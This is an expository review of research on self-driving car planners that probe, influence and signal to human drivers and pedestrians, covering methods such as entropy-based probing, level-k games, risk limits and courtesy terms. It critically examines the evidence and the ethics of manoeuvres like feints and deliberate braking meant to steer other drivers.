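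In an invented example, the car edges $r$ metres towards the lane and the driver slows by $h$ metres per second. She dislikes both slowing and being crowded, so her reward is $-h^2 - 3(r-h)^2$. Her best reply is $h = 0.75r$, and the formula gives the same 0.75. The car's reward is $4h - 1.5r^2$, so it gains when she slows and loses by edging over. If the planner ignores her response, edging over only lowers the car's reward, so the car stays put. Including her response in the plan makes it best to edge over by one metre, with a predicted slowing of 0.75 metres per second.

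The reward weights describe a driver's lasting preferences. This formulation cannot represent a driver who changes her mind, because her behaviour changes only when the car's does.

### How people responded

Sadigh tried the planner in three simulated scenes. In each, a control car was rewarded for going fast and avoiding collisions, and the experimental car's reward had an extra term for what the human driver should do. When the extra term penalised the driver's speed, the car moved in front of her so that she would brake. When it rewarded the car for getting her to move left or right, the car blocked two lanes and left the third open. At a junction, the car backed up slightly to get her to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. The planner also merged in front of a driver when its only objective was to reach its destination sooner.

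Ten people then interacted with the car in a two-dimensional driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the car was trying to slow them ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$) and moved sideways in the intended direction ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$). At the junction, they went first significantly more often ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$).

These test statistics are large, but they come from repeated measurements of the same ten people. It is also not very surprising that people brake when a car pulls in front of them. The useful finding is that a planner with one crude model for all drivers can find manoeuvres that change people's driving in the direction it predicts. It predicted the size of the change less well, and real drivers' speeds did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The size matters when merging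 into a tight gap, which depends on how much room the driver makes.

### Moving in order to learn

Drivers differ, so one set of reward weights won't fit them all. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, let the planner keep a belief $b$ over several possible drivers and added a reward for making that belief sharper:

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log b(\theta)$$

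$\theta$ is the driver's hidden state, and $H$ is the entropy of the planner's belief about it, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and, with two possible states and base-2 logarithms, peaks at 1 bit when they are equally likely. $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the car's ordinary reward, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that reward and reducing entropy. To predict how much an action will reduce entropy, the planner works out how a driver in each possible state would respond. It favours actions that would produce different responses.

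In the main example, the driver in the next lane is either attentive or distracted. While the self-driving car stays in its own lane, both kinds of driver keep going as before, so watching the driver reveals little about which kind she is. If the car nudges towards the other driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down, or speeds up if she is aggressive, while a distracted driver carries on.

Suppose that an attentive driver visibly slows after 80% of nudges and a distracted one after 20%. If the planner starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, one nudge moves it to 80% if the driver slows or 20% if not. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the reward for the nudge is 0.28. If the planner is already 95% sure that the driver is attentive, the average reward for the same nudge is only 0.06. The reward for probing therefore shrinks as the planner becomes more certain.

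Eight people aged 21 to 26 tested this in the driving simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. For both attentive and distracted drivers, the car that probed gave the correct state a higher probability than a car that only observed. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability of attention was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car did better than these averages, but Sadigh and colleagues do not show that its estimates were good enough to act on. They also made the distracted driver model by hand, lowering the weight on avoiding collisions.

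Probing helps most when a driver's situation hides what she wants. Her desired speed is usually easy to estimate, but not while she is stuck behind the automated car, because she shows only that she is willing to go as fast as the car does. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated such a driver in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*. She wanted to drive at 25 metres per second but was behind an automated car that started at 20. The car alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of actions chosen to change its current belief about her as much as possible. After 50 seconds, its most likely estimate of her desired speed was 23.56 metres per second, while a car that only watched settled on 19.86.

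The same method can also reveal what a driver intends. In a simulation in Sadigh's thesis, the car has to find out whether the driver beside it wants to merge into its lane. It slows and shifts away from her, which makes room. If she wants to merge, moving over is now her best action, so the car can infer her intention when she does. She completed the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward had no term for helping her.

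Entropy is an imperfect measure of the value of information, though. In the merge example, the car should move in only if the probability that the driver will yield is above 95%. Suppose the ramp has room for one nudge, and she drops back 80% of the time if she is yielding and 20% if she isn't. If the car starts with a 50% belief that she will yield, the nudge provides an expected 0.28 bits of information, but the car stays on the ramp because the belief cannot rise above 80%. If it starts at 90%, the nudge provides only 0.10 bits, but if she drops back, the belief rises to 97% and the car can merge. The entropy reward is therefore higher for the nudge that cannot change the car's decision. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that their method improves estimates of drivers, not that it solves the POMDP better, and they set $\lambda$ by experiment.

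### Drivers who reason about the car

In the Stackelberg model, the driver takes the car's plan as given. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) instead assumes that drivers reason about how the car will behave, and that some do so with more sophistication than others. It uses level-k reasoning, an idea from experimental economics. A level-0 driver treats everyone else as a stationary obstacle. A level-1 driver assumes that the others are at level 0 and responds accordingly, and a level-2 driver assumes that they are at level 1.

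Each driver is also noisily rational, as in Baker and colleagues' model of the alien in the maze. If closing the gap is worth one unit more to her than yielding, she closes it 73% of the time with a rationality coefficient of 1 and 99% of the time with a coefficient of 5. The planner isn't given her level or coefficient, so it maintains a probability distribution over both.

Before the drive, the planner calculates how good each action is for a driver at each level. On the road, it searches four steps ahead and updates its belief along every simulated branch. This search can already account for the choices a probe opens up later, but Dai and colleagues also add an entropy reward. The reward probably helps because the benefit of most probes takes more than four steps to appear. One of the car's five actions is to shift half a metre towards the target lane without changing speed.

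The test was a lane change forced by a stopped vehicle ahead, run in the driving simulator CARLA. The comparison planner used a neural network to predict what the other cars would do.

| Cars in target lane | Planner | Time to merge | Collisions | Failures to merge in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level-k with entropy reward | 5.5 s | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | Level-k without it | 7.0 s | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | Neural-network planner | 20.1 s | 0% | 0% |
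| 6 | Level-k with entropy reward | 10.2 s | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | Level-k without it | 12.6 s | 12% | 10% |
| 6 | Neural-network planner | 31.5 s | 4% | 16% |

Each row summarises 50 runs, so 2% is one crash. If we include another setting with two cars, the level-k planner crashed 7 times in 150 runs with the entropy reward and 15 times without it. This suggests that probing makes merging safer, but the numbers are small. The neural-network planner crashed only three times, mostly because it waited for everyone to pass, and it often ran out of time in the six-car setting.

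Dai and colleagues usefully tested the planner against simulated drivers who did not follow the level-k rules. Half the tests used drivers who would yield when the car came close, and the other half used drivers who wouldn't. But the planner assumes that a driver's level and coefficient never change, so it cannot represent someone who learns during the encounter that the car backs off when challenged.

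### Joining probing, influence and a limit on risk

The entropy reward has another flaw when an intention can change, because it increases with certainty regardless of what the driver intends. A car could earn the reward by provoking the lane driver into closing the gap, which would make her intention very easy to predict. The planner needs a second term that gives more reward for the preferred intention.

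Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, add such a term, along with a belief that has two levels. The upper level holds the driver's intention, which may be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The lower level holds motion modes, the different ways of carrying out each intention. A driver who means to yield might ease off gradually or brake suddenly. With $\pi_i$ for the probability of intention $i$, $w_{ik}$ for the weight of mode $k$ within it and $\ell_{ik}$ for how well that mode explains the latest observation, the update is

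$$L_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}, \qquad \pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi_i L_i}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j}$$

Suppose that, within yielding, the planner gives gradual slowing a weight of 0.7 and sudden braking a weight of 0.3. The driver then brakes suddenly. If the likelihood of the observed motion is 0.1 under gradual slowing and 0.6 under sudden braking, the score for yielding is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. If the only other intention scores 0.05 and the two started out equally likely, the probability of yielding rises from 50% to 83%. Within yielding, the weight on sudden braking rises from 0.3 to 0.72, which the planner can use to predict how she is likely to continue.

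The car then minimises the sum of a probing term and an influence term. The probing term is the expected entropy, or uncertainty, at both levels. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which taken literally would favour greater uncertainty, but the text describes reducing it.) The influence term measures how far the car's predicted motion differs from a target distribution representing safe, cooperative behaviour.

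A third part of the method limits the risk of each manoeuvre using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. In the experiments, the planner simulates 100 futures and averages the costs of the worst five. If 95 futures have a cost of 0, four have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 60, the ordinary average is 1 but the CVaR is 20. The planner rejects any manoeuvre whose CVaR exceeds a set threshold, even if its average cost is low.

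In 500 simulated merges, the car using the new planner succeeded in 96% and took 2.0 seconds on average. With three other planners, it succeeded in 82% to 92% and took between 4.7 and 6.8 seconds. The probing method of Wang, Lyu and Dolan, which has no limit on tail risk, performed worst. At a junction without signals, the new planner succeeded in 94% of 500 runs, compared with 78% to 88% for the others. It also left the smallest gaps, averaging 7.6 metres in the merge. Chakravarty and colleagues call this deliberate and safe because the planner still met its CVaR limit on tail risk.

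Those results depend heavily on the simulated drivers, who reacted to probes deterministically and predictably. Such drivers are nearly ideal for a planner that learns by provoking reactions. The car still failed in one merge out of 25, and Chakravarty and colleagues report crashes in fast, dense traffic, where it had no room for a useful probe.

The method also treats intentions as more static than the word "shaping" suggests. Designers fix the list of intentions, the motion modes and their typical speeds before the drive, using expert judgement or clusters of recorded behaviour. In the paper's illustration, the driver looks aggressive at first, then neutral, then cooperative, and the paper attributes part of this change to the car's influence. But the update includes no probability that a driver switches intention, so the filter would be slow to detect that she had given way. The influence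 term describes only the car's motion and includes no rule for how that motion changes her intention.

### When to stop probing

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, let the planner's uncertainty decide both how much it probes and how much room it leaves. If $P$ is the variance of its estimate of the driver's characteristic, the planner's "clarity" is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+P}$$

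The planner's penalty, $1-c$, falls as $P$ falls, but with diminishing returns. Cutting $P$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by 0.17, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it by only 0.04. The required safety margin also grows in proportion to $P$. The car therefore keeps further away and probes more when it has little information about a driver, and does less of both as it learns, without needing a rule for when to switch. Across 5,000 simulations, the success rates were 94.6% in merges and 93.2% at junctions, with collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%.

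The paper proves that what the car gives up by probing stays below a limit that shrinks as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. The proof assumes that the driver's characteristic is fixed. If the driver's intention could switch, $P$ would grow again between observations, and a car that had stopped probing would have to widen its safety margin and probe again. The margin could adapt naturally to this change, but the limit on what the car gives up would need a new proof.

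### Drivers who learn about the car

A few recent planners let the driver's hidden state change in response to the car. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) consider drivers who repeatedly meet the same automated car. If the car always backs off, they learn not to let it in. A fixed driver model would not account for this, and the car's merges would get worse with each encounter.

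BAIT tracks two hidden quantities. The first, $\phi$, is the driver's opinion of the car, from 0 for assertive to 1 for defensive, and it drifts slowly as she gains experience. The second, $z$, is how she currently weighs progress against safety, and it can change within an encounter:

$$z' = z + \alpha\left(z^*(\phi) - z\right) + \text{noise}$$

Here $z^*(\phi)$ is the weighting that her opinion of the car pulls her towards. If she thinks the car will always give way, she puts more weight on her own progress. For example, if that weight is 0.3, her opinion pulls it towards 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, then the weight rises to 0.4 at the next step, before noise. By merging firmly, the car lowers $\phi$ and makes her more willing to yield next time.

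Earlier planners for repeated encounters kept this kind of influence by behaving unpredictably, so that drivers could not learn to exploit them. Mun and colleagues show that this unpredictability narrows safety margins and makes people trust the car less. Their planner gives weight to both influence and predictability, and requires the car to do its immediate task well regardless. In simulation, a study with human drivers and trials with real vehicles, it drove about as well as the unpredictable planners, and participants in the human study trusted it significantly more.

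This is the clearest example so far of a planner that models how its own actions change another driver. But it plans ahead from its average estimate of $\phi$ and $z$, so it has the same weakness as the mean-state planner in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change study.

### When the response does not come

Every planner described here fails if it relies on a response that the driver doesn't make. The Stackelberg version is the most vulnerable because it plans around a single best response and allows for no other. Learning the reward from recordings may make this worse, because drivers tend to change lanes where they already expect someone to let them in, so the data overstate how often people yield.

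Probing can mislead a planner too. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the driver's state as fixed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes her. Suppose that, in a merge, the lane driver is 90% likely to yield, but the nudge annoys one willing driver in five into closing the gap. If she then drops back slightly, a planner that assumes a fixed intention raises its estimate of the probability that she will yield to 97%, when the correct figure is 91%. With the rewards from the earlier merge example, this planner moves in because it calculates an average gain of 0.43, but the true average is a loss of 0.86.

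The planner's probabilities are wrong, so a smaller penalty on caution won't fix this. Its switching rule needs to include the chance that the car provokes her, and each manoeuvre needs a way out that stays safe even if she does nothing. The car can therefore try to influence her only before it needs her cooperation. It may edge over to invite her to drop back, but it shouldn't cross the line until she has.

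### Steering people who have not agreed to it

Unlike the volunteers in the driving simulators, a driver on a public road has not agreed to a test of her attention, and she carries part of the risk while the car's passengers get most of the benefit. The test is also most dangerous for the distracted driver it is meant to detect, because she won't react. In the study with eight drivers, the car returned to its own lane when the driver was distracted. But Sadigh reports that the reward used in these experiments sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the other vehicle and caused collisions.

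One reply is to limit the risk. Chakravarty and colleagues say their CVaR bound keeps probes within what people will tolerate, but a designer picks the threshold without asking those people. Small probes are easier to defend. For example, Dai and colleagues' half-metre shift would keep a centred car 1.9 metres wide inside a 3.5-metre lane, since the car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

Risk limits do not resolve the complaint about manipulation. In one scenario from Wang, Lyu and Dolan, the automated car works out that the driver behind wants to go faster, then brakes in front of her so that she will change lanes. Wang, Lyu and Dolan justify this partly by calling drivers "egocentric", too attached to their own lane to move unless blocked. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) similarly proposes slowing in front of impatient drivers to serve goals for the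 road as a whole. Although the driver may well end up better off, the car has created an obstacle to change her choice, and she has no way of knowing that it did so on purpose.

Designers can make the car count what it does to her. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\left(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\right)$$

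$C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what her cost would have been in some alternative situation. The plan is penalized, with weight $\lambda_c$, for making her worse off than in the alternative, but it isn't rewarded for making her better off. Suppose that merging just ahead of her has a cost of 1 for the car and raises her cost by 4, while merging behind her has a cost of 3 for the car and doesn't change hers. The car merges ahead of her only if $\lambda_c$ is below 0.5. In simulated lane changes, a higher $\lambda_c$ made the car leave a larger gap in front of the driver, and when she was going fast enough, it merged behind her.

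How courteously an automated car behaves depends a lot on the alternative its planner uses to judge whether it is inconveniencing a human driver. Take the case when a driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car going straight on. If the planner compares her situation with one in which the car wasn't there, a standard that is generous to her, the car slows down for her. If it compares her situation with one in which the car simply kept going, the car goes first without a courtesy penalty and keeps whatever advantage it already has.

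Sun and colleagues also fitted their model to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway. On 53 others, the version with a courtesy term came closer than the version without it to the paths people had driven. This suggests that drivers care about the inconvenience they cause, although other features that favour larger gaps might have fitted just as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't settle how courteous an automated car should be. Their car was also courteous to only one person at a time, and because the courtesy term penalises only inconvenience, it wouldn't discourage a deception that caused none.

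The remaining defence of deliberately influencing drivers is that all driving influences other people. A car that stops at the end of a ramp, for example, makes those behind it brake. Sadigh also describes deliberate influence as more assertive and, in many settings, safer. This defence is a good answer to anyone who wants automated cars to have no effect on others, which is impossible, but it is a weaker justification for choosing an effect on someone and searching for the manoeuvre that produces it.

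A better test seems to be whether the movement is honest. When a car edges over because it is planning to change lanes, the movement accurately signals its plan, and the driver can refuse to let it in. In Sadigh and colleagues' nudging experiment, the nudge was a feint, because the car was rewarded only for gaining information and avoiding collisions and so had no reason to change lanes. A planner that valued information only for its effect on the car's own manoeuvre, as a full POMDP solution does, would have had no reason to nudge.

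## Showing intention through movement

When an automated car edges towards a lane because it plans to merge, it sends an implicit signal, a message conveyed through its motion. The signal reflects the car's actual plan, but a driver in that lane still has to understand it soon enough to act on it. To send clear signals on purpose, a planner needs some measure of how a movement looks to the person watching.

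### Legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion legible if an observer can infer its goal early. They assume that the observer uses inverse planning, as people did when they watched the alien in Baker and colleagues' maze. The observer compares the motion so far with the cheapest way of reaching each possible goal:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{0:t}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\left(-\left[C(\xi_{0:t}) + V_G(x_t) - V_G(x_0)\right]\right)$$

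Here $\xi_{0:t}$ is the motion up to time $t$, $C$ is its cost, and $V_G(x)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from position $x$. The square bracket is the cost that the motion has wasted if $G$ was the goal all along. For a motion that lasts $T$ seconds and has the true goal $G^*$, the legibility score is

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0:t})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

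The weight $T-t$ makes early understanding count for more.

Suppose the lane driver thinks the car is equally likely to merge ahead of her or behind her. The efficient way to merge ahead is to drive straight down the ramp at her speed and steer across at the last moment. For the first few seconds, this is also the efficient way to start merging behind her, so her estimate of the chance that the car will merge ahead stays at 50%.

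The car could instead speed up slightly and drift towards the line. Say this adds 0.2 units to the cost of going in ahead and 2 units to the cost of going in behind. She then puts the probability that the car is going in ahead at $e^{-0.2}/(e^{-0.2}+e^{-2})$, or 86%.

Over a five-second approach, an observer might assign the car's true goal probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 after each of the first four seconds if the motion is efficient, and 0.70, 0.86, 0.95 and 0.98 if it is legible. Averaging these with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives scores of 0.54 and 0.83. A planner that maximised only this score would tend to exaggerate the car's movements, so it also has to penalise inefficient motion.

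Legibility conflicts with the contingency plans described earlier. The first part of such a plan suits every continuation, so nobody watching can tell which one the car will choose. If the car holds its speed beside the gap to see whether the driver in the lane will yield, she may wait too, because she can't tell whether it will merge.

### What the other driver expects

To communicate, the car also needs a second-order belief, an estimate of what the other driver thinks the car will do. Without this estimate, the car can't tell whether the driver has understood its signal, and it may misread her response.

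Suppose a self-driving car is on a ramp and a driver on the highway holds her speed. If drivers have seen that the car is trying to merge, those who mean to yield might hold their speed 20% of the time, and those who don't 90% of the time. A planner that started with a 50% estimate that she will yield should lower it to 18%. But if drivers think the car is going to stop on the ramp, both kinds would hold their speed 90% of the time, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

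*How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) builds this into a planner for two cars meeting at a junction. Each driver minimises a safety penalty plus $c$ times a penalty for being held up. The paper calls $c$ the driver's intent, but $c$ measures aggressiveness, which is closer to a trait. The automated car considers every combination of the other driver's $c$ and the $c$ that the other driver attributes to the car, since both are unknown. For each combination, it works out the Nash equilibria, which are pairs of motions where neither side would gain by changing only its own. It then keeps the combinations that best explain what the other driver has just done.

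At one point in a simulation by Ren and colleagues, an aggressive driver creeps forward. This makes sense only if the driver is aggressive and believes that the automated car is aggressive too. A planner that considers this possibility infers that the driver is aggressive and stops the car before the junction. The comparison planner assumes the driver already knows the car is cautious, in which case the driver should either stop or rush through. Creeping is closer to stopping, so this planner infers that the driver is cautious, and the car keeps going and has to back out 20 time steps later.

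Wang, Ren and colleagues measured the benefit of second-order beliefs in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, using 50 simulated encounters for each pairing of cautious and aggressive drivers. When both drivers were cautious, the planner gave the correct type an average probability of 73% with second-order beliefs and 53% without them ($p = 0.03$). The other three pairings showed no significant difference. They suggest this is because aggressive driving is easy to recognise and an aggressive car quickly makes a cautious driver reveal her caution by yielding. Both explanations are plausible, but one $p$-value of 0.03 among four tests is weak evidence of a benefit.

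Both papers let the driver's opinion of the car change at every step but keep the driver's aggressiveness fixed, so they cannot represent a driver whose own preferences change.

Second-order reasoning also covers what other people can see. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, an automated car waiting to turn keeps two other drivers on a collision course from seeing each other. Once the car's model includes whether the drivers can see each other, the car backs up to clear their view.

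### A pedestrian who reacts to the car

*A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, 2020) reduces this reasoning to one hidden variable, the pedestrian's current idea of who will cross first. The model has no variable for the car's intention. It represents the fact that the pedestrian can't see this intention only through the effect of the car's speed and position on the pedestrian's decision.

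The pedestrian's intention can change at every time step. The chance of a change depends on how much time he has before the car arrives and on whether he is reckless or cautious.

| Time gap | Pedestrian | Chance that he goes on meaning to cross first | Chance that he switches to crossing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Reckless | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Large | Reckless | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Small | Cautious | 0.14 | 0.10 |
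| Large | Cautious | 0.74 | 0.70 |

This is close to the full transition rule for intentions, $P(m' \mid m, \theta, q, u)$, which most planners in the earlier sections simplified. The car can shrink the gap by speeding up, which makes the pedestrian more likely to wait. But the last two columns differ by only 0.04 in every row, so his previous intention hardly matters, and the model in effect draws a new one at each step based on the size of the gap and his character. Hsu and colleagues set these numbers by hand and say that psychological experiments could supply better ones.

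The planner earns a reward for speed and a large penalty if the car and the pedestrian are on the crossing at the same time. It earns no reward for gaining information or for making its intention clear. It searches for a plan with DESPOT, the sampling method that Bai and colleagues used in their golf cart.

In a field study by Schneemann and Gohl (2016), human drivers handled ambiguous crossings by slowing first and then watching how the pedestrian responded. The simulated car was bolder and often kept up a moderate speed, which Hsu and colleagues interpret as signaling an intention to go first. A cautious pedestrian then slowed to let it pass, while a reckless one sped up. When the researchers let the car flash its headlights, at a small penalty, the car and the pedestrian settled the crossing order sooner.

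The team also ran 46 trials with a real car, which slowed to 3 metres per second and handed control to the planner 14 metres from the crossing. The pedestrian was a manikin on a remote-controlled car, and its operators intended either to send it across before the real car or to let the real car pass. The trials show that the planner can run on a vehicle and follow a pedestrian's apparent intention, but they provide little evidence that the car's movement changes a real pedestrian's mind.

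### Two drivers who read each other's speed

In the planners described so far, a car predicts what a person will do. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) instead models two human drivers as equals. Each driver has a plan, a belief about where the other will be, and a limit on acceptable risk. Each learns about the other only by observing the other's speed and position.

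Their test case is a merge of two single-lane roads, where each driver starts 50 metres from the merge point and controls only acceleration. Each driver plans four seconds ahead by minimising

$$\sum_n \left[(v_n - v_d)^2 + a_n^2\right]$$

where $v_n$ is speed at step $n$, $v_d$ is desired speed and $a_n$ is acceleration. Safety isn't part of this cost. The driver keeps the plan until the perceived risk of a collision rises above an upper threshold, then looks for a nearby plan that brings the risk down far enough. Drivers here look for a plan that is good enough instead of the best one.

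The belief consists of 16 normal distributions, one for each quarter-second of the next four seconds. Each describes how far the other car will have travelled by then. If the mean is $\mu_0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for the position $t$ seconds ahead, observing a speed $v$ changes them to

$$\mu_1 = \frac{\mu_0\,\sigma^2 + v\,\sigma_0^2/t}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2/t^2}, \qquad \sigma_1^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2/t^2}$$

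Here $\sigma = a_c t/6$, and $a_c$ is the largest comfortable acceleration, 1 m/s².

For example, suppose two drivers are level, both doing 10 m/s, and their plans would put them both in the shared lane, 40 metres ahead, in four seconds. At first, each expects the other to be 40 metres ahead by then, with a standard deviation of 6.7 metres. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so each driver perceives a 50% risk of overlapping. If one driver then sees the other still doing 10 m/s, the standard deviation shrinks to 2.5 metres and the risk rises to 93%. If she sees him doing 8 m/s, the position she expects for him moves back to 33 metres and the risk falls to 17%. She can then keep her plan, so his slower speed works as an offer to let her go first.

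Siebinga and colleagues simulated four merges.

| Starting conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Left driver at 10 m/s, right at 9 m/s, due to miss each other by 0.2 m | Left sped up slightly and merged first |
| The same speeds, but on a collision course | Both braked, then left accelerated and merged first |
| Equal speeds, with a lower tolerance for risk on the left | Left braked early and right merged first |
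| As above, but with the left driver's lower risk threshold raised from 0.2 to 0.3 | Left accelerated and merged first |

The first three results look like human behaviour, but the fourth shows a weakness in the model. Slightly changing a setting that mainly controls how often the cautious driver replans made her accelerate hard and get through first, reversing the order. The model counts only collisions as risk, so her high speed didn't count as dangerous.

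The drivers also do not try to communicate their intentions. Each carries out the next step of a plan, and the other draws conclusions from it. Because the standard deviation shrinks with every observation, a driver who watches someone alternately brake and accelerate becomes more certain about where that person will be. The filter with no switching probability had a similar fault. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not solve it.

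Unlike that study, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) compared the model with human data. Pairs of people resolved merging conflicts in a linked driving simulator with a view from above. They changed their acceleration in steps, holding it constant in between, rather than adjusting it continuously. Which driver merged first depended mostly on the cars' initial speeds and positions, and much less on who was driving. An updated model reproduced who went first, the gaps they left, and the misunderstandings that arose when both drivers began with the same action. The effect of the initial conditions suggests that signals matter most when neither car has a clear lead.

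### Lane changes as persuasion

In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for which signal to send in each situation. The receiver knows the rule and uses it to update their belief by Bayes' theorem.

Suppose 30% of merging cars urgently need to change lanes, and drivers already in the lane yield to a car if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it's urgent. If only urgent cars edge over, drivers yield to 30% of merging cars. If three in seven of the non-urgent cars edge over too, 60% of merging cars are edging over. Half of these are urgent, which is just enough for drivers to yield to them all. Mixing bluffs with honest signals therefore doubles the share of cars that drivers yield to, but it can't raise the share further, because the drivers' estimates of the chance of urgency must still average out to the prior of 30%.

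Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, apply this idea to lane changes. The sender is the driver who wants to change lanes, and the signal is her trajectory $\zeta$. The driver in the target lane uses it to infer $\theta$, the weight she puts on completing the lane change:

$$\mu(\theta) = \frac{P_0(\theta)\,P_{L0}(\zeta \mid \theta)}{P_{L0}(\zeta)}$$

$P_0$ is the prior and $P_{L0}$ is the probability of the trajectory for a level-0 driver, who is noisily rational and assumes that everyone else will keep a constant speed. The receiver interprets the trajectory as if the sender were a level-0 driver, but the sender is a level-2 driver who plans around that interpretation. This weakens the link with the economic theory, because a receiver who doesn't know the sender's real rule can be misled on average.

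The receiver drives according to a "virtual" gap that depends on how likely he thinks the lane change is. If he is two seconds behind the car ahead, would be half a second behind the merging car, and gives the lane change a 40% chance, he acts as if his gap were $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.4$ seconds. A clearer signal raises his estimate of that chance and shortens the virtual gap, so he drops back.

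The sender chooses a trajectory by adding up four rewards: her own interests, a benefit to others, a reward for expressing herself, which the paper calls pride, and a reward for inquiry. The reward for expression is

$$R_{\text{pride}} = e^{C_{EX}}\left(1 - e^{-D_{KL}\left[P_{L0}(\theta \mid \zeta)\,\|\,P_0(\theta)\right]}\right)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trajectory moves the receiver's belief. $C_{EX}$ is larger when the trajectory ends in a good position for changing lanes. With $C_{EX}$ at zero and two possible values of $\theta$, moving the receiver's belief from 50% to either 90% or 10% gives a reward of 0.31, so the term rewards clarity in either direction. The paper first defines pride using the sender's true preference but then approximates it with the belief that her trajectory produces, so a misleading trajectory gets the same reward as an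 accurate one.

The inquiry reward is the mutual information between the receiver's next trajectory $\zeta_O$ and his hidden preference $\theta_O$ for following distance:

$$R_{\text{inquiry}} = e^{C_{LI}}\left[H(\theta_O) - H(\theta_O \mid \zeta_O)\right]$$

This is the expected fall in entropy from the earlier work on probing, scaled by $C_{LI}$, which describes how much the sender needs to listen.

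Li and colleagues fitted the weights on these rewards to 24 mandatory and 16 discretionary lane changes from NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings. In one lane change, the driver slowed before moving over. The model without communication predicted that she would stay in her lane and accelerate. The full model predicted the slowing, because slowing scored slightly lower on self-interest (4.06 instead of 4.18) but much higher on inquiry (1.78 instead of 0.91).

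The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

| Lane changes | No communication | Full model | Without pride | Without inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, training | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Mandatory, test | 1.72 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Discretionary, training | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Discretionary, test | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

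The paper's headline figure, a reduction in error of up to 20% for mandatory lane changes, comes from the training data. On test data the reduction was 15%, and for discretionary lane changes it was about 6%. The test is also lenient, because each lane change lasted about 15 seconds and supplied 50 overlapping three-second scenes, 35 for training and 15 for testing. The model was therefore tested on lane changes it had already partly seen, which is weak evidence of how well it would predict new drivers. The claim that inquiry matters more than pride holds only in part, since removing pride hurt predictions slightly more than removing inquiry did on the mandatory test scenes.

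Surprisingly, the average fitted weight on pride was negative for both kinds of lane change (−0.14 and −0.18), and only two of the 16 discretionary lane changes had a positive weight. Drivers apparently preferred not to reveal their intentions clearly, so an automated car that learned to signal by copying them might also signal unclearly.

Ten people then drove in pairs in two linked simulators that recreated NGSIM scenes, and filled in questionnaires afterwards. Within the low range of the model's pride value, higher values correlated with higher ratings by drivers of how clearly they had expressed themselves ($R^2 = 0.71$, $p = 0.07$). Drivers' ratings of how well they had understood the other driver correlated only weakly with the model's matching measure ($R^2 = 0.12$, $p = 0.08$). The paper describes these correlations as significant, but neither meets the usual 5% standard. Both drivers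 were human, so the study also doesn't show how people would interpret an automated car's movements.

### Whether a car's movement changes people's decisions

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues studied people turning left across the path of an oncoming automated car (*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, 2024). According to *In the driver's mind* (2024), people accepted the gap more often when the car slowed slightly than when it kept a constant speed. This kind of influence would be useful in planning. But slowing also gives the turning driver more time, so part of the effect may come from the larger gap rather than from drivers reading the slowing as a signal.

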